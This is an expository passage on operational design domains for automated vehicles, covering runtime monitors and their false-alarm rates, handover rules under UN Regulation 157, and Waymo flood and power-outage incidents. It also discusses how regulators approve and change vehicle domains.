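A photograph taken at 40 km/h on a wet street can look identical to one taken at the 30 km/h limit, so a method that examines only images cannot detect this exit. The carnival dragon breaks no rule about road, weather or speed, so φ stays true even though the detector's training data may include nothing like it.

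Dario and colleagues accept that, in theory, some familiar data could lie outside the ODD and some of the ODD could be unfamiliar. For simplicity, they draw the familiar data inside the ODD, because developers normally collect training data to match a domain they have already specified. Their own dataset shows that this assumption can fail, since 36 per cent of its training images lay outside the approach cone.

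They also distinguish two ways for an image to be unfamiliar. In a covariate shift, the appearance changes but the content does not, as when the light fades or the sensor becomes noisy. In a semantic shift, the content is new. A few statistics such as brightness may reveal a covariate shift, but they can miss a semantic one, since an image of a carnival dragon can have ordinary brightness. Detecting a semantic shift takes a method that can interpret what is in the image, which is close to the recognition problem the monitor was supposed to guard against.

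Neither event is the same as a mistake by the detector, since a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. Dario and colleagues therefore add a third kind of monitor, which checks for signs that the model is failing. They call inputs that the model gets wrong "out of model scope".

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for their runway detector and tested them on the same 2,212 synthetic images.

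The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the six ranges of the approach cone. The out-of-distribution monitor calculated each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It flagged an image if any of these was more extreme than in nearly all the training images, with a cut-off such as the outermost 1 per cent.

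The model-scope monitor checked values inside the network. During training, the researchers recorded the values in the layer just before the output whenever the detector was right. They sorted these values into groups and drew a box around each group, running from the smallest to the largest value in every dimension. In use, the monitor flagged any detection whose values fell outside all the boxes. The first two monitors ran before the detector, and the third ran after it.

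The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all the images. The last follows from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
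| ODD and model scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected about 39 per cent of the images on which the detector was right. The error rate on the images they let through was only slightly lower than before, at about 18 per cent instead of 20.

The result looks even weaker when compared with chance. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5 per cent of the images and caught errors on 4.6 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 4.1 per cent. The out-of-distribution monitor was about as close to chance. The model-scope monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

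Dario and colleagues seem too generous in taking the way the gains add up as a sign that the monitors complement one another. The three monitors together caught 9.7 per cent, but three that rejected images at random, at the same individual rates, would have caught about 8.6 per cent. The ODD monitor, however, is meant to detect whether the aircraft is in the cone, not to predict errors, and it did that perfectly when given exact position data.

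Dario and colleagues also tried the monitors on their altered test images, which had five kinds of corruption (excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise), each at three strengths. The ODD monitor could not detect any of these, because it checked only position and orientation. This matters most for fog, because the written ODD requires clear weather, so every foggy image was an ODD exit. The out-of-distribution monitor caught some of these exits, rejecting about 40 per cent of the images in the lightest fog and 95 per cent in the heaviest.

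However, it was an erratic substitute. Under the lightest random noise, it rejected almost every image, though the detector was still right on 68 per cent of them. Under a medium "frosted" blur, the detector's error rate nearly doubled to 39 per cent, but the monitor rejected 19 per cent of the images, the same share as without blur. This blur evidently barely changed the four properties. The model-scope monitor caught few of the errors due to corruption. Under the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 82 per cent of images, and this monitor caught failures on fewer than 5 per cent of all images.

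This was one small detector with deliberately simple monitors, and better ones surely exist. But Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

### Warning before the boundary

A monitor that reports an exit only after it has happened leaves little time to respond. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, give a rule for warning earlier. The system forecasts the ODD attributes *k* time steps ahead and raises an alert when

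Pr(*x*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub> is outside the ODD | data up to time *t*) > *c*

where *x*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub> is the list of attribute values at that future step and *c* is a threshold. They use two thresholds, a lower one for a standard warning and a higher one for a critical warning. As an example they take *k* = 10 steps of half a second, or five seconds, and say that the horizon should cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a safety margin.

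For attributes such as position, physics gives a good forecast. For others, they suggest a simple statistical model in which the true value drifts at random from step to step and the sensor adds noise to it. Suppose the shuttle's developer adds a rule that visibility must be at least 200 metres. The current estimate is 230 metres, with a standard deviation of 10. Each half-second step adds a random change with a standard deviation of 5, and the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the forecast reading ten steps ahead is

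10² + 10 × 5² + 10² = 450

so its standard deviation is about 21 metres. The limit is 30 metres below the estimate, or 1.4 standard deviations, and the probability of a reading below it is about 8 per cent. If the developer has set the thresholds at 5 and 20 per cent, the shuttle issues a standard warning. If the estimate falls to 215 metres, the probability rises to 24 per cent and the warning becomes critical.

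The rule covers only the state at step *k*. A vehicle could leave its domain after two seconds and be back inside after five, so a developer who wants to know about any exit within the next five seconds has to forecast the whole path. The random-drift model also assumes that the fog is as likely to thin as to thicken, so the rule will predict the exit late if the shuttle is driving steadily into a fog bank, unless the developer adds a trend to the model.

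Forecasts of this kind do not predict sudden changes, such as a burst water main, so Ríos Insua and colleagues add a separate alert that fires when a new observation had a very low probability under the model. The driver then at least learns that something has changed, even if no attribute has crossed its limit.

### When a fault shrinks the domain

Ríos Insua and colleagues include the vehicle's own state among the ODD variables, for instance a minimum tyre pressure. A vehicle can therefore leave its domain when something on board fails, even if the street around it has not changed.

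In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (2018), Colwell proposed changing the domain during operation to match what the system can still do, so that the vehicle keeps as much function as possible after a failure instead of stopping for every fault. Colwell and four co-authors also published an architecture for this in 2018, which Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues describe in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020). Health monitors check the system's components, and a manager turns their results into restrictions on the ODD, producing a "restricted operational domain". Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating inside this smaller domain, and a supervisor then selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

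Suppose the shuttle's lidar fails and its camera alone can reliably find a child only from 12 metres away. With half a second to react and friction of 0.7, the shuttle can stop within 12 metres from about 35 km/h. The manager therefore adds a clause to the formula:

φ ∧ (speed ≤ 35)

A shuttle doing 45 km/h on a clear street is now outside its domain and can return to it by slowing down. Without the restriction, the monitor would have kept evaluating the old φ, which describes a shuttle with a working lidar.

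The method requires the developer to work out in advance how each fault changes the domain. Ten components that can each work or fail give 1,024 combinations. The method also depends on detecting the fault, and a camera with a smeared lens may keep delivering images without reporting an error. Nolte and colleagues note that Colwell's team deferred the question of how the driving software should use the monitoring results. Nolte's team wants a vehicle to adjust its ordinary decisions to its remaining abilities. They also think it may need a separate fallback layer, because such decisions can take seconds and some errors require a faster response.

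### Why most alarms can be false

Because exits are rare, even a monitor that sounds excellent can raise alarms that are hard to trust. Suppose, for illustration, that exits begin in 1 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and that the monitor catches 99 per cent of them and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 other minutes. About 10 of every 11 alarms would then be false.

In a million minutes there are 100 exits, and the monitor catches 99. In the remaining 999,900 minutes it raises about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

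99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. Catching the last missed exit would hardly change this figure. Cutting false alarms to 1 in 10,000 minutes would raise it to about half.

One false alarm in nearly 17 hours of driving seems tolerable for a single vehicle. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would have about 600 false alarms and 60 real exits daily. If every alarm stops the vehicle, the fleet will make about 600 unnecessary stops a day. If every alarm goes to a human driver, the driver will learn that most alarms are false.

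Developers can require two monitors to agree before raising an alarm. If their mistakes were independent, both would raise a false alarm in only one minute in a million. Together they would still catch 98 per cent of exits, and about 99 per cent of alarms would be real. But two monitors that use the same camera are unlikely to fail independently, since if one misclassifies a reflection as standing water, the other may well do the same. Letting either monitor raise the alarm increases false alarms, which is why the three landing monitors together rejected so many good images.

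Another way to tolerate false alarms is to respond mildly, for example by slowing down instead of stopping. Slowing causes little disruption if the alarm is false, but the vehicle may still drive into danger if it is real.

### Waymo's cars and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Electrek (2026) reported that the water carried the car into Salado Creek, and nobody was hurt.

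In this case the sensing worked well enough to recognise a possible danger, but the response was wrong. Waymo likewise said that on higher-speed roads its vehicles might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too deeply flooded to cross. The filing does not explain why the software did this. One plausible reason is that most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stopped for all of it on a fast road would risk being hit from behind. Stopping in time would also have required early detection. From 40 mph on a wet surface with friction of 0.4, a car needs about 41 metres to brake, plus 9 metres for half a second of reaction.

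Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its fifth- and sixth-generation systems capable of driverless operation. Its interim remedy, applied on the day of the incident, was to narrow what it calls the "approved scope of operation". It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This shrank the ODD to compensate for the cars' bad response to water inside the old one, but did not change that response.

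The smaller domain depended on information about where flooding was likely, and in Atlanta that information came too late. On 20 May, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road there and got stuck. Claims Journal reported that Waymo monitors National Weather Service alerts to guide its plans, and that the car reached the water before the service had issued any alert about flash flooding. Waymo told AJC, the Atlanta newspaper, that such alerts were only one of its inputs, but the others did not keep the car off the road either.

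One car's behaviour in Atlanta that day looks more like a failure of detection. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for AJC, said that her car got stuck three times and that a 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. First it pulled into a flooded church car park for safety, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. Then, by her account, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the right lane, which had more water, although cars in the left lane were getting through. A passenger cannot know what the software had registered, so the car may have detected the water and misjudged its depth. But it did not slow down at the second flood, whereas the car in San Antonio did. The interim restrictions were also aimed at higher-speed roads, not places like the church car park.

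AJC asked how a Waymo would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. A weather-based limit would not help in that case, because no forecast or flood alert covers a burst main. The car would have to detect the flooding and respond to it on its own.

By 21 May, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and its San Antonio service had been suspended since late April, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Quartz (2026) reported that the company was updating its software for detecting flooded roads. Halting service across a whole city acts as a monitor with a very high rate of false alarms, since most streets are passable for most of the storm, but it is probably the safest choice for a company that cannot tell in advance which streets will flood.

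Flooding stopped Waymo's cars again in San Francisco on 18 November. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, described a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The San Antonio car should also have stopped, but choosing where to stop is a separate problem. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

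Waymo suspended the service that day, at around 11 a.m. according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record's registry of incidents. According to the entry, Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. If so, the company had the forecast in time and judged that a smaller fleet could keep driving.

Five days later, Waymo acted before the storm, closing its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November. It did so because of official safety advice, exceptionally high tides and forecasts of severe rain, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. An early pause works whether the weakness is in detection or in response, because no car is on the road, but it corrects neither weakness.

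The recall was supposed to lead to a permanent fix. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) recorded that the remedy was still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it. Waymo does not appear to have filed a final remedy for flooding by the end of November, although it filed a software remedy for a separate recall over freeway construction zones.

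## What the vehicle does at the boundary

When an ODD monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle still has to respond, often within seconds and in moving traffic. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the floodwater but went into it anyway. SAE calls the vehicle's response the fallback, which begins when the vehicle leaves its domain or when a failure stops the system from driving reliably. SAE treats fallback and driving as separate functions because a system that drives well inside its domain may still be unable to safely stop driving.

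### Fallback at Levels 3 and 4

At Level 3, the system issues a "request to intervene" to a person in the vehicle or at a remote station. This person does not have to watch the road but must be able to notice an alert. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and the person takes over and either drives on or stops the vehicle. Many exits from the operational design domain therefore don't end in a stop. For example, when a traffic jam clears and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature reaches its limit, the driver takes over and continues the trip.

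A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without relying on anyone to respond. SAE defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or return to its depot. Some Level 3 features can also pull over when there is a clear shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 because they need a human when the shoulder is missing or blocked.

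The fallback can fail. The human may ignore the request, or a total loss of power may disable the automated driving system. For these cases, a vehicle may have a failure mitigation strategy, which brings it to a controlled stop in its current path. SAE classes this as a function of the vehicle, not the driving system, so it doesn't count as a Level 4 fallback. The difference matters in a safety argument because a working driving system can look for a good place to stop, while a failure mitigation strategy may have no working perception to guide it.

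### Remote assistance

A person elsewhere can also advise a Level 4 vehicle. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The driving system still does all the steering and braking. Waymo's cars also contact a remote team when it is unclear how to proceed, and the remote operator does not take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

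| Response | Who drives | When it applies | Intended result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback at Level 3 | The human who stands ready | ODD exit or system failure | The human drives on or stops |
| Fallback at Level 4 | The driving system | ODD exit or system failure | Minimal risk condition |
| Failure mitigation strategy | A separate vehicle function | The human doesn't respond, or the driving system is disabled | Controlled stop in the current path |
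| Remote assistance | The driving system, with human advice | A situation the system cannot manage | The trip continues |
| Remote driving | A human, over a data link | Depends on the service | The human drives in real time |

A vehicle may need advice while still inside its ODD. In another SAE example, a vehicle meets unannounced roadworks, and a remote human gives it a path around them. With remote assistance, a person thus solves part of the recognition problem case by case, for example by identifying a bag or a traffic cone. If a remote human had to perform the fallback, SAE would class the feature as Level 3. A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition even if no remote human responds.

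### The rule for automated lane keeping

SAE's definitions set no times or distances, but *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets them for automated lane keeping systems. In SAE's terms, these systems are Level 3 features because a driver must be ready to take over. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

The regulation limits the feature to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h. The current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during an emergency stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, summarises four later supplements without mentioning any change to the speeds, times or distances used here. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposed fifth supplement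 that would exempt lane keeping systems already approved under a newer UN regulation on automated driving.

The car must still detect pedestrians on roads where they are banned. The United Nations also requires the system, at speeds of up to 60 km/h, to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at walking pace. The test therefore covers a stranded driver on the carriageway, whose presence a map cannot rule out.

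The regulation divides the events that end automated driving into two kinds. A planned event is known in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit on the driver's route. An unplanned event is unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening", and the examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The system must recognise "all situations" that require a handover, while the manufacturer declares the types of situation that trigger a handover request. Tests can check the declared types but cannot establish that the list is complete.

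The sequence after a request runs as follows:

1. The system shows a visual warning, adds a sound or vibration, and switches off any film or game on the car's own displays. It keeps driving and may slow down.
2. Within 4 seconds, the warning becomes more urgent and includes a vibration or similar physical signal, unless the car is stationary.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. A severe failure allows it to start at once.
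4. The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It aims for the safest stopping place it can reach, and stays in its lane if it cannot change lanes.
5. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the car will not move again until the driver moves it.

The system must also check that the driver is available by looking for at least two signs, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues the request to take over. A driver who falls asleep just after a successful check could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or almost 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to brake, even if the system starts the manoeuvre as early as the rule allows.

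### How much road a handover needs

Suppose the driver never responds, and the car holds its speed *v* for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels

*d* = 10*v* + *v*² / (2 × 4)

with *v* in metres per second.

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance during the 10 seconds | 166.7 m | 361.1 m |
| Braking distance | 34.7 m | 163.0 m |
| Total | 201.4 m | 524.1 m |
| Minimum forward detection range | 46 m | 150 m |
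| Distance beyond that range | 155.4 m | 374.1 m |

A car that holds its speed will usually need at least this much road, because 10 seconds is the shortest permitted wait and 4 m/s² is the normal limit on braking.

A planned exit from the domain, such as leaving the motorway, is easy to handle because the map shows where it will happen before the journey starts. The United Nations requires the system to ask the driver to take over early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, a system that makes the request one kilometre ahead can give the driver 23 seconds before it has to brake, and a position error of 10 metres makes little difference to that time.

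For an unplanned event, the rule requires only that the request come "upon detection". Suppose the car detects, at the limit of its sensors, that the lane markings end 150 metres ahead. At 130 km/h it reaches the unmarked stretch in 4.2 seconds. A driver who takes over after five seconds does so 31 metres into that stretch. If the driver never responds, the car stops 374 metres into it.

The minimum detection range was evidently set for stopping for an obstacle rather than for leaving the domain. The regulation bases its figures above 60 km/h on braking at 5 m/s². At that rate, a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h needs 130 metres to stop, which leaves the system about half a second to react. The vehicle can brake harder in an emergency, but this endangers the traffic behind, so the system needs a gentler response when it has only left its domain.

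If the car slows at 2 m/s² from 130 to 60 km/h during the 10-second handover and then brakes to a stop, it needs about 296 metres instead of 524, which is still nearly twice the minimum sensor range. Bad weather is even harder to handle, because the car may already be in the rain when it detects it.

When a vehicle leaves its ODD suddenly, the system has to keep driving for a while in conditions it wasn't designed for. SAE accepts that a system may operate temporarily outside its ODD during the fallback. The developer therefore has to leave a margin between the ODD boundary and the point where the vehicle can no longer drive safely. For example, a rain limit of 2.5 mm/h is a poor choice if the detector starts to miss pedestrians at 2.6 mm/h.

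### Responses short of a stop

A vehicle can often get back inside its domain without stopping, as the shuttle does when it slows down on a wet street. If a lane ahead is closed, the vehicle may be able to take another street. If it loses a side camera, it could avoid lane changes and turns across traffic until it reaches the depot.

The United Nations regulation requires a graded response of this kind to poor visibility. The car must adapt its maximum speed to how far its sensors can detect and to the grip of the road. For example, the regulation pairs a detection range of 75 metres with 90 km/h, so a car whose range drops from 150 to 75 metres in fog should slow from 130 to about 90 km/h, or lower if the road is slippery. It needs to hand over control only when slowing is not enough.

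In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) distinguish three policies for faults in the vehicle itself: carry on normally, continue with reduced ability, or perform only a minimum risk manoeuvre. They argue that engineers have to choose the policy when they design the hardware, because the policy determines which parts must survive a fault. A car that has to take its passengers home after a computer fails needs more working equipment than one that only has to reach the kerb.

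Ferreira and Fallahi rate each remaining ability by the weakest layer it needs, such as sensing, computing or steering. If a car keeps 90 per cent of its sensing but only 40 per cent of its steering, its ability to pull over is rated at 40 per cent. They also check sensing separately in each direction. This is useful because a car can keep nearly all its sensors but lose the one that covers the lane between it and the shoulder, and it would then have to stop where it is. Their case study uses a generic vehicle with invented parameters, so it illustrates the method but provides no evidence about how well real cars cope.

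In all these schemes, the last resort is to stop the vehicle. That is a sensible default when it can no longer drive reliably, but two incidents in San Francisco show how stopping can go wrong.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car also hit her. According to Cruise, the car misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. It stopped with a rear wheel on her leg (Koopman, 2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*), but she survived.

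Cruise's lawyers commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of its body had hit her, and located itself incorrectly. These errors led it to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

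The conditions were probably inside the car's ODD. The errors concern the woman, the impact and the car's location, not an unsuitable road, hour or kind of weather. A person trapped under the car, like the power line across the shuttle's lane, is not on an ordinary list of ODD attributes, so a monitor that checked only those attributes would have raised no alarm.

Leaving the traffic lane after a collision is often reasonable, because another vehicle may hit a stationary car. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under the car or against it, and *H* the harm from moving in that case. Let *q* be the probability that staying put leads to another crash, and *C* the harm from that crash. Moving is the better choice only if

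*pH* < *qC*

*p* may be small enough to justify moving after a glancing side impact, but it is large after a frontal impact with a pedestrian, and the car should then stay where it is until someone has looked underneath. The manoeuvre meant to reduce risk depended on identifying the type of collision correctly, which the car had just failed to do. Fallback often has to work when the vehicle's perception of its surroundings is least reliable.

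### Waymo's cars at the dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and stayed there.

Dark signals were inside these cars' ODD, according to Waymo. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waited at the intersections for answers.

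The Voice of San Francisco, reporting on a city hearing in March 2026, counted 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to count stops as cars. It also reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car by hand. That is about 4 per cent of the stoppages, so the car eventually moved off again after nearly all of them.

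The stops still did harm. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his home. According to the Transportation Authority, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. A car stopped at an intersection may well satisfy SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition, because that definition covers the risk of a crash and not the harm to a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind the car.

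Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves. It could have done so earlier, but its staff told the hearing that Waymo had wanted passengers to finish their trips and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

### When the whole fleet needs help at once

According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Whether that is enough depends on how many cars need help at once.

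Suppose *N* cars share *c* assistants, each request takes *s* minutes of an assistant's time, and each car drives for *T* minutes between requests. When all the assistants are busy, they complete *c*/*s* requests a minute, and the average wait for an answer is

*W* = *Ns*/*c* − *T* − *s*

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 70 assistants, and each request for help takes 2 minutes to handle. On an ordinary day, a car might need help once every two hours of driving. About 13 assistants would be busy at a time, and if the requests were independent, that number would almost never come near 70. If a power cut shortened the interval to 8 minutes, the average wait would rise to nearly 13 minutes. At any moment, about 280 cars would be driving, 70 would be getting help and 450 would be standing still, waiting for an assistant. Clearing the queue would take 160 assistants.

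The times in this example are invented, the 800 cars were not all in the area at once, and the assistants were also covering other cities. But the calculation shows why staffing for ordinary days gives so little protection. Although each request was cautious for a single car, together the requests used up the help that every car was relying on.

The same power cut also overloaded the other ways of reaching the company. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Axios reported that the mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road.

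No attribute of the street would have revealed the problem, because each intersection looked like one that the cars could handle. Waymo could add an attribute such as "a remote assistant can answer within 30 seconds" to the ODD. The cars would then detect that they had left the ODD as soon as the wait for an assistant exceeded the limit. But if they responded by stopping where they were, they would cause the same gridlock. The new attribute would help only if the cars could find somewhere to park without remote help.

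Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its director of product management said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the example, this would lengthen *T* again, which helps more than hiring a few extra assistants. The drawback is that a car now crosses some intersections where it would previously have waited for a human to check. Waymo also told the hearing that it had trained more hotline staff and begun to sort problems by urgency, but the San Francisco County Transportation Authority notes that Waymo would not disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

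The new instruction deals with only one cause that can stop many cars at once. A flood can do the same, and an earthquake could darken the signals, block the streets and cut the mobile network at the same time. Without the network, neither the instruction nor the remote assistants could reach the cars.

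## Who sets the boundary and how it moves

After the power cut in San Francisco, Waymo decided on its own when its cars could cross dark junctions without asking a human. Regulators also have a say in where and when the cars may drive at all. The manufacturer proposes the ODD, a regulator may approve or narrow it, and one or the other moves the boundary again in response to events on the road.

Waymo's domain in California has changed several times. In October 2018, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Waymo the first permit in California to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reported that the permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of 65 mph, day and night. On 21 November 2025, the DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area. CBS News' *California DMV expands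 permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that the cars had previously been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly to the Los Angeles city limits in the south. A year later, the DMV removed freeways from the domain. The 2025 expansion changed only where the cars were allowed to drive, not how well they could drive.

### Who writes the domain and who approves it

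Lawmakers in California, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United Nations all leave the first draft of the domain to the company. They differ in who approves it and what they require of the vehicle at the domain's limits.

| Rules | Who writes the ODD | Who approves it | Must the system detect its limits? | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California permits | Manufacturer | DMV | Manufacturer certifies that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside the ODD | New rules adopted on 28 April 2026, some phased in later |
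| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer | A national type-approval authority | Yes | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Developer, as intended "locations and circumstances" | Secretary of State for Transport | Left to regulations made under the Act | Passed, with full implementation planned for 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer | The approval authority of a country that applies it | Yes | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |

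The European Commission's 2022 regulation sets the most demanding requirements for detection. The manufacturer must set measurable limits, and the system must recognise those limits, detect when a condition no longer holds and anticipate when the vehicle will leave the domain. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, light, lane markings and the category of road. A developer in Europe therefore can't define a domain by rainfall unless the vehicle can assess the rain. Approval of a vehicle type doesn't determine where the vehicles will run, because member states keep the right to regulate their own traffic.

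Since 2022, the EU has let each manufacturer register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) set technical requirements for valet parking so that the Commission could lift the limit there first. Valet parking is one of the easiest domains to bound, since the car parks itself in a parking area at no more than 30 km/h, but the Commission still had to deal with uncertainty about whether the car is inside it. If the car appears to have left its ODD, for instance because of a brief positioning error, and the system then confirms that it is inside, the trip may continue.

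Under the British Act, the Secretary of State authorises a vehicle with a self-driving feature by reference to the locations and circumstances in which the feature is meant to drive. The Act doesn't use the term "operational design domain". It became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations, and in June 2025 the government set a target of full implementation in the second half of 2027. Until those regulations exist, it won't be clear how precisely a developer will have to define "circumstances".

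The UN regulation, the newest of the four, lets a manufacturer choose its own domain and argue that the system is safe there, whereas UN Regulation No. 157 fixes the kind of road and the top speed for automated lane keeping. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the new regulation was adopted on 24 June and was expected to enter into force about a month later. But in a notice issued on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls the text a draft and explains how countries can notify their disagreement. The underlying treaty gives them six months, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists its number as 185.

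The UN also has a parallel text for countries such as the United States that don't use type approval. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a framework that relies on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. The manufacturer again describes the ODD.

Negotiators have had trouble with what a system may do outside its domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists a proposal to replace "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" in the UN's guidance. The new wording seems fairer, because a car caught in a cloudburst on a motorway has left its domain without breaking any rule, and it still has to drive somewhere safe.

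It makes sense for the company to write the domain, because under SAE's definition the ODD depends on what the developer designed the system to do. But the regulator then starts from the company's list of conditions. An official can ask for better evidence about rain, but will find it much harder to ask about a condition that neither the company nor the official has thought of.

### What California requires when a domain changes

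California has the most detailed procedure for changing a domain. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer applying for a permit to name the restricted conditions in which its vehicles cannot drive themselves reliably. The DMV's examples include snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones. The manufacturer must also explain how the system reacts when it encounters one of these conditions or is outside the ODD.

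The DMV has to approve most expansions before the company puts them into effect. These include a new type of road, a new area, different days or hours, and the removal of a restricted condition. Raising the top speed needs approval only if the increase is more than 15 mph, but 15 mph is a large increase for a slow vehicle. A company could go from 25 to 40 mph without approval, which lengthens the braking distance on dry asphalt from about 9 metres to about 23. A pedestrian detector with enough range for 25 mph may not have enough for 40.

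The maker of an ordinary car must test it for 50,000 miles throughout the intended ODD before first deploying it, and for 25,000 miles before expanding the ODD. These distances can expose frequent problems but not rare ones. A failure that happens on average once in 16,700 miles has about a 5 per cent chance of never appearing in 50,000 miles of testing, as does one that happens once in 8,350 miles when the test covers 25,000. The DMV also asks for a safety case, so it evidently doesn't rely on mileage alone.

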